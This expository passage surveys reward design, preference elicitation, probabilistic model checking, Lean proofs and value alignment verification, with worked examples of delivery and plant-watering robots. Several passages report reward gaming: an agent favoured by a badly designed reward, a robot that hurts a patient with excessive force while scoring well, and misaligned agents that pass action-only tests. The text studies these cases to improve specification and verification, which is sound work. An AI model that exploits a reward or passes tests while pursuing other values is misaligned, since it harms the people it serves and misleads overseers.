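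Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy departed from the goal. Booth and colleagues found that experts tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, whereas the agent adds up rewards over time. For example, rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for not being hungry seem reasonable, but they can favor an agent that never eats. If the food and water are six steps apart, an agent that goes back and forth averages only about 0.2 per step because it spends so much time walking while thirsty, whereas an agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking averages about 0.35.

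Most of the experts (68%) also overfitted the reward to their own algorithm or settings, and a different reward would have worked better across a wider range of algorithms and settings. In a separate computer experiment with 5,196 rewards, the rankings of rewards under different algorithms or settings were largely uncorrelated. A good training run is therefore weak evidence that the reward expresses the goal.

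People also use rewards to suggest how to reach a goal. In a study of a simulated moon landing, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that 10 of 11 participants chose dense rewards, which the agent receives along the way, over sparse ones. A high reward for a state may therefore mean only that the designer thought the state was a useful step.

### A plan the robot can't carry out

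*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) shows how a mistaken instruction can still be informative. A user asks a robot for tea and suggests that it fetch the ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb. If the robot ignored the suggested plan and simply made tea, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

Instead, the robot simulates the plan in a model of what the user believes. In the resulting end state, there is tea, it contains good leaves, and the robot has used the ladder. The method assumes that this end state would satisfy the user, so the true goal *G*\* lies somewhere between what the user said and what the user expected:

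stated goal ⊆ *G*\* ⊆ expected end state.

If the robot can bring about the whole expected end state in its own way, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time, starting with those most likely to settle whether an acceptable plan exists. It rates a fact as more likely to be part of the goal if wanting it would explain why the user's plan was longer than necessary. Here the robot can't make "the robot used the ladder" true, so it asks whether that matters.

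Asking users "Is that all you need?" would not reveal requirements they take for granted. They never think to specify that tea should contain water, because they can't imagine making it any other way, but they can say whether they would mind if it didn't.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems in five domains. In 13 of them, the robot could reach the whole expected end state and asked no questions. The method avoided far fewer questions in Blocksworld, a block-stacking domain, where the robot asked up to 7.3 of 8 possible questions on average. A program with access to the true goal answered the questions, and the robot had a complete model of the simulated user's beliefs.

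### The expectations behind a reward

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends this approach to MDPs. Its framework includes the person's model of the agent, the policies the person thinks a reward will produce, and a set of expectations. Each expectation constrains how often the agent visits certain states, measured by discounted occupancy. "Never enter the bedroom" requires zero occupancy, and "reach the plant" requires more than zero. A reward is good enough for the person if every policy they anticipate meets all the expectations in their own model. It is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the agent's model violates an expectation.

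In the paper's main example, one button leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, but the person confuses the two. Any reward that the person thinks will lead to safety then makes the robot press the unsafe button. The paper concludes that there may be no single "true" reward that works in both the person's model and the robot's.

This example depends on attaching the reward to button presses. A reward of 1 for arriving at the safe state would work in both models, because the person and the robot disagree only about which button leads there. People's mistakes therefore cause fewer problems when they reward outcomes than when they reward actions. Mistakes can still cause problems, because nobody thinks to penalise an outcome they believe is impossible.

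To recover the expectations, the algorithm assumes that it knows the person's model and that the person wants the robot to visit some states and avoid others. Suppose an owner gives a robot in the hall a reward of 1 for reaching the plant, where the trip ends. The owner thinks the robot can only get there along the corridor, because the bedroom door is locked.

The algorithm runs two linear programs for each state. The first looks for a policy that is optimal in the owner's model and visits the state as often as possible. If that policy never visits the state, the owner may want the robot to avoid it. The second looks for an optimal policy that never visits the state. If there is none, the owner may want the robot to go there.

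| Place | Optimal policies in the owner's model | Possible expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | All pass through it | Visit |
| Plant | All end there | Visit |
| Bedroom | None enter it | Avoid |

In fact, a gate blocks the corridor and the bedroom is open, so the robot can't meet all three possible expectations. Another linear program finds the policy that comes closest in the robot's own model. With *x* for occupancy and *d* for the amount by which the policy fails each expectation, it minimises *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ subject to

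*x*(bedroom) = *d*₁, *x*(corridor) + *d*₂ ≥ 0.5, *x*(plant) + *d*₃ ≥ 0.5.

(The published version has 0 where this one has 0.5, but every policy satisfies that, so the program needs some positive minimum.)

With a discount factor of 0.9, going through the bedroom incurs a penalty of 0.9 for entering it and 0.5 for missing the corridor, or 1.4 in total. Staying in the hall incurs 0.5 for missing the corridor and 0.5 for missing the plant, or 1.0, and no random mixture of the two has a lower total. The robot therefore asks whether it has to visit the corridor and the plant. If the owner says no to the corridor and yes to the plant, reaching the plant becomes a fixed requirement. Every remaining policy enters the bedroom, so the robot asks whether it should avoid the bedroom. If the owner says yes, the robot reports that no acceptable policy exists, and if the owner says no, it sets off.

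Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of grid with up to 144 squares, again using a program to answer the questions. Their method asked between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average, and its average running time never exceeded four minutes. An earlier method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about a single true reward, left between 0.9 and 6 expectations unmet on average. That method couldn't ask questions, so the comparison mostly shows the value of asking.

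The algorithm can guarantee that its policy breaks no expectations only if its model of the person is right. If people may also expect policies that are good but not optimal, the algorithm has to consider every state that at least one such policy visits or avoids. This increases the number of possible expectations, and probably the number of questions the algorithm has to ask.

### Goals that people think unavoidable

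People may also leave a goal unstated because they think the robot will achieve it whatever plan it follows. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tourist who asks for directions to a museum and looks forward to crossing the river and passing through the city centre on the way. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, so both seem inevitable. An assistant that knows about the metro may plan a route that skips them.

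The researchers call a state a *bottleneck* if every successful route passes through it. Their method collects the bottlenecks from each model the person might have in mind and identifies which ones the robot can visit on the way to the goal. The robot first asks about those it can't reach. They prove that this order minimises the expected number of questions. The robot can't confirm any plan while an unreachable state might still be required, and a single "yes" to such a question shows that no plan will work.

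In simulations on 64-square grids, the method asked 3.2 questions on average in three of the four domains, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In the fourth domain, both asked 3.2.

Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots and asked which they would buy. One asked a single question, and the other asked 22 in a museum scenario or five in a coffee scenario. Thirty-seven people chose the robot that asked one question. This shows that people dislike long questionnaires, but the study didn't measure which robot better identified what they wanted. The study also gives reason to doubt the method's assumption that people always answer correctly. Only 68% of answers matched the optimal plan, and almost none did on a question about loading coffee beans.

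### Asking only what affects the policy

These methods look for expectations that the reward leaves out. A designer may also know what the reward should depend on but not how large each part should be. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, keep a set of all the rewards that remain possible and choose a policy that is reasonably safe under every one of them. (Regret here measures the designer's risk from not knowing the reward. The regret model of preference describes how people judge behavior.) The regret of a policy π under a reward *R* is the value it gives up compared with the best policy for *R*:

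regret(π, *R*) = max over π′ of *V*(π′, *R*) − *V*(π, *R*).

The method picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all possible rewards. Suppose a robot has time for one job a day, and the designer knows only a range for each job's reward.

| Job | Lowest reward | Highest reward | Worst-case regret of always doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | 4 | 10 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Dust the shelves | 5 | 7 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
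| Sort the post | −10 | 3 | 10 − (−10) = 20 |

Watering is the safest single job, but a robot that waters with probability 5/8 and dusts otherwise does better, with a worst-case regret of 1.875. Its regret is 1.875 both when watering is worth 10 and dusting 5, and when watering is worth 4 and dusting 7.

The designer then asks whether one reward is at least the midpoint of its range. Sorting the post has the widest range, but asking about it wouldn't help because it can never be the best job. Regan and Boutilier therefore multiply the width of each range by how often the chosen policy, or the rival that does best against it, performs that action. Watering scores highest, so the designer asks whether it is worth at least 7. If so, always watering has no regret and the questions can stop. If not, the lowest achievable worst-case regret falls to 1.2. The designer can turn the question into a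 choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, so people don't have to judge the number directly.

In tests on random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, the method needed fewer than 100 questions on average to prove that a policy was optimal. About 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, because most of it had no effect on the policy. In a problem of sharing computing resources among servers, which had 900 state-action pairs, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions covering roughly 107 of those pairs. The answers in all these tests came from a known reward.

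### From objectives to weights

Regret-based elicitation begins with a list of states and actions, but most people would rather begin with what they care about. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a workflow that starts from a description of the task in ordinary language:

1. List the objectives and keep asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to "minimise time".
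2. Find measurable *outcome variables* for each objective, such as trip duration in seconds.
3. Map which variables cause which others, and select the cheapest set that accounts for all the important ones. An algorithm for network flows can do this quickly.
4. Ask the person to compare made-up outcomes, such as a faster trip and a cheaper one, and use the answers to set the weight of each variable.

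Each comparison in the last step rules out roughly half of the remaining weights. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of variables, and the result is a weighted sum.

The published work contains no experiments, so it does not test the workflow with people. The workflow also assumes that a weighted sum fits the person's goal. One of its suggested variables, the peak acceleration during a trip, depends on the whole history, but the workflow has no step for adding the highest acceleration so far to the state.

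Both this workflow and regret-based elicitation save time by skipping any question whose answer follows from earlier answers, so the answers can't contradict each other. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would still end up with a precise set of weights or a policy with no regret, and neither method would detect this. The absence of conflicts, which Shi and Knox present as an advantage, simplifies the mathematics but removes the evidence that would show that no reward of this form fits the person.

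### Interfaces that change the answers

Another way to make answers fit a model is to influence the people who give them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery van game that Knox and colleagues had used to compare models of preference. They taught all participants the same rewards, then tried to get them to judge short paths either by partial return (the sum of the rewards) or by regret (the distance from optimal behavior).

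| What the researchers changed | Model they aimed for | People (changed / control) | Shift towards that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's total reward | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Significant |
| Displayed each path's regret | Regret | 43 / 42 | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate total reward | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate regret | Regret | 10 / 10 | Significant |
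| Taught total reward in one game, asked about another | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Significant |
| Taught regret in one game, asked about another | Regret | 10 / 10 | None |
| Asked which path has "better immediate outcomes" | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Significant but small |
| Asked which path reflects "better decision-making" | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slight, not significant |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the van to random places, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with". The new wording was meant to get people to consider the value of where the van ended up, but the only significant shift was towards regret. So a designer can't assume a change in wording will have the intended effect.

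The evidence about wording is also weaker than it appears in the table. The significance tests treat each answer as independent, but the roughly 450 answers in each group came from nine people, and answers from the same person tend to be alike. The researchers also removed 33 of the 60 participants in the wording experiment, mainly for poor understanding or inattention, and excluded all "can't tell" answers.

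These methods can improve measurement only if people have a goal that exists independently of the methods. Otherwise, they just make people's answers agree with the model. In this experiment people did have such a goal, because the researchers had taught them the rewards and could check whether a program recovered them. Most of the changes helped the program learn rewards that led to good driving. The exception was teaching people to calculate total reward, which made their answers fit the partial-return model better but made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to that model's known problem with constants added to every reward.

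No such check is available for a person's own goal. Suppose a designer teaches the plant's owner to compare two days by giving each watering a fixed number of points and choosing the day with the higher total. The owner's answers would fit a Markov reward on the robot's location almost perfectly, even though no such reward can express the goal of watering the plant once a day. The good fit would show only that the owner had learned the rule.

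Changing the question seems easier to defend than training people to calculate an answer. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous because people may be judging the result or the driver's decisions. A designer can find out which by asking a clearer question. Teaching people a formula replaces the judgement the designer wanted to measure. In either case, the designer should test the learned reward on something the interface didn't influence, such as the person's reaction to new behavior or their answers to a neutral question.

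### What an interface needs to detect a misfit

To reveal that a reward doesn't fit, an interface must let people give answers that no such reward would predict. Asking them to choose between two clips, with no other option, rules out many of these answers.

Suppose the plant's owner watches clips of the afternoon visit and is asked whether the robot should water. If the robot watered on half of the mornings and the owner remembers which, the answers will split evenly. A designer using a model based on location will conclude that the owner doesn't care. If the owner could also answer "it depends on what came before" and say what, the designer would learn that the model is missing one bit, whether the robot watered that morning.

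People also need separate answers for "equally good" and "cannot compare", because only the first is a reason to give two options the same reward. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the true reward is close to the number in the question, which treats a missing preference as a near tie. Leaving such answers out, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, makes a model look more complete than it is. If someone can't compare 30 out of 100 pairs and the model predicts 95% of the other answers, it has accounted for only about two thirds of what the person said. The designer should also ask why the person couldn't choose, since the clip may have been unclear.

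Repeating some questions helps estimate how accurately any model could predict a person's answers. If a person gives the same answer to a repeated question 82% of the time, and errors are independent and equally likely on every question, the error rate is 10%, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that captured the person's preferences exactly would then predict 90% of the answers correctly. If the best available reward function predicts only 70% of new answers, these errors can't explain the gap between 70% and 90%. Repeating a question in different words would also show how much the interface affects the answer.

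Finally, people should see what an agent trained on the learned reward does in situations they haven't considered. An owner who believed the bedroom door was locked may not think to object to the robot going in there until they see it come out. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) builds this into reward design by proposing new environments for testing the current reward. In one study, 14 robotics experts revised rewards for a simulated self-driving car over four rounds. The researchers used seven tests, separate from the reward, to count unwanted behavior such as collisions and leaving the road.

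People may not be able to tell from video alone whether a robot is doing what they want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write rewards, train agents on them and revise the rewards by trial and error. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see on video. In these assistive tasks, people's ratings of whether the robot had done the job correlated only weakly with the benchmark (0.36), compared with 0.78 for simpler tasks such as pressing a button. An interface for such a robot should therefore display the force alongside the video.

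The two video raters, both co-authors of the paper, agreed much more about whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) than about whether it had done so naturally (0.54). With only two raters, these figures are rough. But if how a robot does a task matters, a designer should collect judgements from the people it will serve and keep each person's judgements separate, because an average could hide an objection that only one person has.

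## What formal verification can and cannot establish about a goal

Elicitation gives a designer a reward, a formula or a list of requirements. *Verification* checks a system against that specification, and *validation* checks the specification against what people want. Computers can do much of the verification and can prove at least four kinds of claim about goals, though each proof relies on assumptions.

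| Claim | What the proof takes as given |
|---|---|
| A theorem about reward is true | The formal definitions and axioms |
| A policy satisfies a formula with at least a certain probability | The formula and the model of the environment |
| Maximising a reward leads to policies that satisfy a formula | The formula, the model and the discount |
| An agent's values match a tester's | The tester's reward, and that the agent acts on the values it reports |

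### Theorems about reward

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. Its small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Lean can check results like the Markov Reward Theorem, for which Bowling and colleagues give a written proof. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to check each step of an accepted proof by hand.

Such checks do find errors. In *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*, Yang examined a widely cited theorem about actor-critic learning, a method that neuroscientists use to model how brains learn from reward. Under the theorem, learning converges, but people usually state it without an assumption that keeps certain quantities bounded. Yang found that learning can diverge without this assumption, and proved a corrected version of the theorem in Lean.

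Proving one theorem doesn't establish the claims around it. Bowling and colleagues also state that their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness, but this equivalence fails when a multiplier is zero, so Lean would reject any proof of it.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) separates translating a theorem into Lean from proving the translated theorem. Lean's kernel checks only the proof, so a person has to check the translation.

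A small slip in translation can make a theorem nearly useless. The continuity axiom allows the break-even probability *p* to be 0 or 1, but suppose someone writes in Lean that *p* must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Let A and B both be one watering of a plant, and let C be two waterings, which the owner thinks is worse. The axiom would then require some gamble with a nonzero chance of two waterings to be as good as one watering for certain, which contradicts independence. Only someone indifferent between all outcomes could satisfy both axioms. Lean would still accept a proof that the axioms imply a Markov reward, because a reward of zero everywhere fits such a person. But the proof that a Markov reward implies the axioms would fail and expose the slip, which is a good reason to formalise both directions.

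Readers also need to know what a proof assumes. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026), which formalises related results in economics, distinguishes hypotheses in a theorem's statement from axioms that the author has added to Lean. A Lean command lists the axioms each theorem depends on, so readers don't have to search for them.

Even a correct, clearly stated theorem may establish little about people. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean 4, then proves that, under certain conditions, a reward model learned from preference data satisfies completeness and transitivity. But any function that assigns each option a number ranks all the options without cycles, so a reward fitted to three people whose majority preferences form a cycle would also satisfy both properties. The proof applies only to the learned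 reward and does not rule out conflict in the preference data.

### How a model checker computes a probability

Suppose a robot can deliver the post by two routes. The short route has two dry steps and then a slippery one, on which the robot delivers the post with probability 0.90. The long route has four dry steps, and its last step succeeds with probability 0.99. If the robot slips, it stops for good. The owner wants at least 95% of deliveries to succeed.

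*Probabilistic model checking* computes such probabilities from a model of the environment, without running the robot:

1. Translate the requirement into an automaton. "Eventually delivered", or F delivered in linear temporal logic (LTL), needs two states, "waiting" and "done".
2. Take the product of the automaton and the MDP, as with a reward machine. One of its states is "hall, waiting".
3. Mark the states where success is already certain, here those with "done", and the states where it is impossible, here those where the robot has slipped. For a formula such as "keep returning to the dock forever", the tool instead looks for groups of states where the robot can stay forever while satisfying the formula.
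4. Work out the highest probability of success from every other state. If *p*(*x*) is this probability in state *x*, then

*p*(*x*) = max over actions of the expected *p* of the next state.

5. Compare the probability at the start with the required one.

Replacing "max" with "min" in the fourth step gives the lowest probability that any policy can produce. In the example, the maximum is 0.99 and the minimum is 0.90. So at least one policy meets the owner's requirement, but not all do, and the tool can return the short route as a counterexample. If the robot could also wait in the hall forever, the minimum would be 0. To check one policy, the tool fixes the robot's choices and computes a single probability.

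Widely used tools include PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset. They are limited mainly by the number of states in the model. A model with 30 yes-or-no facts can have about a billion states, and storing one eight-byte number for each takes 8.6 gigabytes. With 40 facts, it takes nearly nine terabytes. Tools can sometimes handle far larger models by compressing them, but compression helps little when a model lacks regular structure. The formula adds to the problem, because its automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

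For larger problems, a designer can simulate a fixed policy many times. About 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate its probability of success to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states. The estimate is no longer certain to be within that margin, and it doesn't show what the best or worst policy would achieve.

The tool itself may also be wrong. One common method sets all unknown probabilities to zero, then updates them repeatedly until they barely change. Suppose each push on a stiff door has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it. A robot that keeps pushing will eventually get through with probability 1, but the first update raises the estimate only from 0 to 0.0001. A tool that stops when changes fall below 0.001 would stop there and report that the robot almost never gets through. Computing an upper bound alongside this lower bound avoids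 the mistake.

*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* argues that when safety depends on the output of an MDP solver, the best assurance comes from proving the solver correct. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify several algorithms that find optimal policies. Their programs maximise expected total reward, so the proofs guarantee only that the solution is correct for the given reward.

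### When the reward and the formula disagree

Let the robot with two routes earn a reward of 1 for a delivery, with a discount of 0.9 per step. The two routes are then worth

short: 0.9² × 0.90 = 0.729

long: 0.9⁴ × 0.99 = 0.650.

The robot takes the short route and fails the requirement. A verified solver would confirm that this policy is optimal, and a model checker would confirm that it succeeds only 90% of the time.

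A penalty for slipping can reverse the choice. If the penalty is *c*, the short route is worth 0.81(0.90 − 0.10*c*) and the long one 0.6561(0.99 − 0.01*c*). The long route is better when *c* is above about 1.07.

This threshold applies only to these routes. If a new carpet shortens the long route by one step, a smaller penalty is enough, and if building work lengthens it, the penalty has to be larger. The 95% requirement stays the same. A designer who has both the requirement and the penalty can recompute the penalty for each new floor plan and have a tool check the result.

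The penalty also doesn't express quite the same goal as the requirement. A robot that takes the short route on four ninths of its trips, chosen at random, succeeds exactly 95% of the time. Its expected discounted reward for deliveries is 0.685, compared with 0.650 if it always takes the long route. If the owner wants the quickest deliveries that meet the target, this mixture is best. But no fixed penalty makes the mixture better than both routes, because its value always lies between theirs.

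We can sometimes prove how two specifications are related without solving the MDP, because a program can decide whether one LTL formula implies another. For example, a permanent ban on wet floors, together with a requirement to deliver the post, implies a ban that lasts until the delivery, but the temporary ban doesn't imply the permanent one.

AutoSpec, Ambadkar and colleagues' method for refining vague specifications, relies on this kind of implication. It guarantees that a policy is at least as likely to satisfy the original formula as the refined one. But the proof doesn't show that either probability is high, and even a formula that no history satisfies would count as a valid refinement. AutoSpec therefore trains a policy after each refinement and estimates how often the policy succeeds.

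### Testing whether an agent shares a tester's values

Model checking requires a policy that the designer can inspect. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) asked whether a short test could show that an agent has the right values, much as a driving test is meant to show that someone can drive. They call an agent aligned in an environment if, from every state, its policy achieves the highest possible value under the tester's reward. A weaker definition allows a shortfall of up to ε.

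Their strongest results assume that the tester knows their own reward function exactly, that the tester and the agent compute reward as a weighted sum of the same features, and that the agent always chooses actions that are optimal for its own reward. The test is then a set of inequalities like those in the linear program used to search for a reward that expresses a task. Each inequality requires the agent's reward to favour an action that is optimal for the tester over one that isn't.

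The two routes need only one inequality. Let the features be "delivered" and "slipped", and suppose the tester's reward favours the long route. The discounted feature counts are:

| Route | Delivered | Slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.650 | 0.007 |
| Short | 0.729 | 0.081 |
| Long minus short | −0.079 | −0.074 |

A robot with weights *d* for delivering and *s* for slipping passes if −0.079*d* − 0.074*s* is positive. With *d* = 1, it passes if its penalty for slipping exceeds about 1.07, the same threshold as before.

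A robot with *d* = −1 and *s* = 0 also passes. It gets negative reward for delivering the post, so it takes the long route to delay the delivery. It is aligned by the definition if these two routes are its only options, because it does exactly what the tester wants. It would refuse the errand if it could, but the test for an environment that allowed refusal would include another inequality, which the robot would fail.

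How many questions the tester needs depends on what the agent can answer. With *k* features, these are the possibilities:

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed for exact verification |
|---|---|
| The agent's reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in particular states | At most *k* |
| Its estimates of long-run value | At most *k*(*m* + 1), if an action can lead to at most *m* different states |
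| Its preferences between histories | Enough comparisons to imply all the inequalities |
| Its action in particular states | No finite number |

The last row is an impossibility result for agents when the tester can't assume how they work or that they are rational. A robot that randomly takes the short route 5% of the time will answer 20 questions in a row correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Asking more questions lowers this probability but never brings it to zero.

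An aligned agent can also fail the inequalities. Suppose the tester considers two routes equally good and a third one bad. A robot that ranks one good route first, the bad route second and the other good route last will always take a good route. It still fails the test, which requires ranking both good routes above the bad one.

Brown and colleagues tried the tests on small grids. In one, the tester's reward was 50 for reaching a goal, −1 for an ordinary square and −50 for water. Two comparisons between histories were enough to verify any agent that met the assumptions. One checked that the agent preferred reaching the goal to visiting more ordinary squares, and the other that it preferred ordinary squares to water. On random grids, tests based on reward weights or preferences caught every misaligned agent. Tests based only on actions sometimes passed misaligned agents.

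They also prove that a tester who can build any environment, and can see the agent's whole policy there, needs only two tests to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and the same reward function. The tests establish that the agent's reward and the tester's are close in every state. If they never differ by more than ε(1 − γ)/2, the agent's policy loses at most ε under the tester's reward. At a discount of γ = 0.9, for example, a difference of up to 0.05 per state means a loss of at most 1.

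But the tester must first have a reward on those states. If the state includes only the robot's location, no reward on it can express an owner's goal of having the plant watered once a day.

Most people can't write down their reward function even when one exists. Brown and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that collects a person's preferences, infers a range of likely weights, and turns the person's answers into test questions. It removes duplicates, comparisons between options that are too close in value under the inferred reward, and questions whose answers follow from the others. In a driving simulator, the best tests were 100% accurate when a program with a known reward supplied the preferences. One of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

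I would expect the fall from 100% to 72%, because the reference is itself an estimate. The guarantees for known rewards no longer apply, and if the algorithm has estimated the person's reward incorrectly, the test will pass agents that share the error. The test also relies on the paper's assumption that the agent's answers match the reward it acts on.

### Whether people can read a specification

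All these proofs require us to trust the specification and the model instead of the system. Supporters of formal methods often say this is easier because people can read a formula but not a neural network. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from the previous decade that made this kind of claim about temporal logic. None of the 25 relevant papers had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

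Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. They used *signal temporal logic*, which is similar to LTL but can include numerical measurements and time limits, such as "stay at least two metres away for the first ten seconds". Participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some plan that satisfied it would let blue lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

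After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases. The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

People tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid. When a specification allowed blue to lose, their judgments were usually wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although they needed to consider every plan. Approving an invalid specification is an especially worrying mistake in a safety check because it hides the failures the check is supposed to find.

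Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (the correlation was 0.28), but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Some specifications appeared as formulas, others as indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem.

The experiment is a limited guide to practice. Participants were new to the task and earned only $0.67 per correct answer, plus a bonus for the highest scores. An engineer who works with one robot for years would probably do better. But the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and those for real robots are often longer.

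*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied students and researchers who already knew some LTL. The study ran for several years and asked participants to translate between English and LTL in both directions, and to judge whether particular histories satisfied a formula. Participants often misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and sometimes omitted "eventually" or "always" or added them by accident. They made many more of these mistakes when writing formulas than when explaining them in English. So a designer who writes a formula should ask someone else to translate it back into English before relying on it.

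Siu and colleagues reanalysed the judgements of histories and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, partly because participants had only two answers to choose from and needed to consider only one history at a time. Participants were still biased towards approval. In one round, people judging histories that violated the formula were not right significantly more often than they were wrong.

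Siu and colleagues cite a study that found a similar gap between recognising symbols and understanding their consequences. Students on a specification course who used Z, another formal language, were right about symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%.

### Checking a reward against separate requirements

A computer could have answered every question in the capture-the-flag experiment, because the rules of the game define winning exactly. Once a computer has a second statement of what people want, it can easily find a bad plan among thousands. A designer can ask someone else to write a few requirements without seeing the reward, then check whether an optimal policy for the reward satisfies them.

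In the two-route example, one person writes the reward "1 for each delivery", and another writes the requirement "at least 95% of deliveries must succeed". Both look sensible, but neither fully describes what the owner wants. Model checking shows that the best policy for the reward violates the requirement. This result doesn't determine which one to change, but the owner can now decide whether saving two steps is worth one failed delivery in ten.

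The same check can reveal that a state omits relevant information. Suppose a designer rewards every watering, and the state includes only the robot's location and the time of day. A colleague writes the requirement "never water the plant twice in one day". The automaton for this requirement records the first watering, although the designer's state does not. The tool finds that the optimal policy always breaks the rule and gives a day with two waterings as a counterexample.

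Requirements can also be wrong. For example, a robot that stays in the hall and never picks up the post satisfies "whenever the robot picks up the post, it eventually delivers it" with probability 1. The designer can catch this by also checking how likely the robot is to pick up the post.

If two requirements differ, a tool can generate a history that satisfies one and violates the other. For the permanent and temporary bans on wet floors, it would show the robot delivering the post and then crossing a puddle. The owner only has to say whether that was acceptable. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend, but didn't test, showing people example runs and asking them to choose between specifications. This might reduce people's tendency to approve whatever they see.

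These checks work best if the people who write the reward and the requirements make different mistakes. Suppose the reward and the requirements each have a 20% chance of omitting a particular important consideration. If the omissions are independent, both will omit it 4% of the time. If the same person writes both, or one writer copies the other's assumptions, the figure could be as high as 20%.

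The model needs a separate check, because the reward and the requirements both depend on it. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for proving facts about neural networks in Lean, keeps track of this dependence. It defines a small grid world inside Lean, so theorems can cover every move in it. For outside simulators, Lean checks the format of the recorded runs, but the theorem doesn't cover the simulator's behaviour.

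The delivery robot's figure of 0.99 has to come from trials on the real floor. Ruling out a success rate of 95% at the usual 5% significance level would take 59 deliveries in a row without a slip. The trials would also have to take place in the conditions where the robot will work, since a floor that is dry in June may be wet in November.
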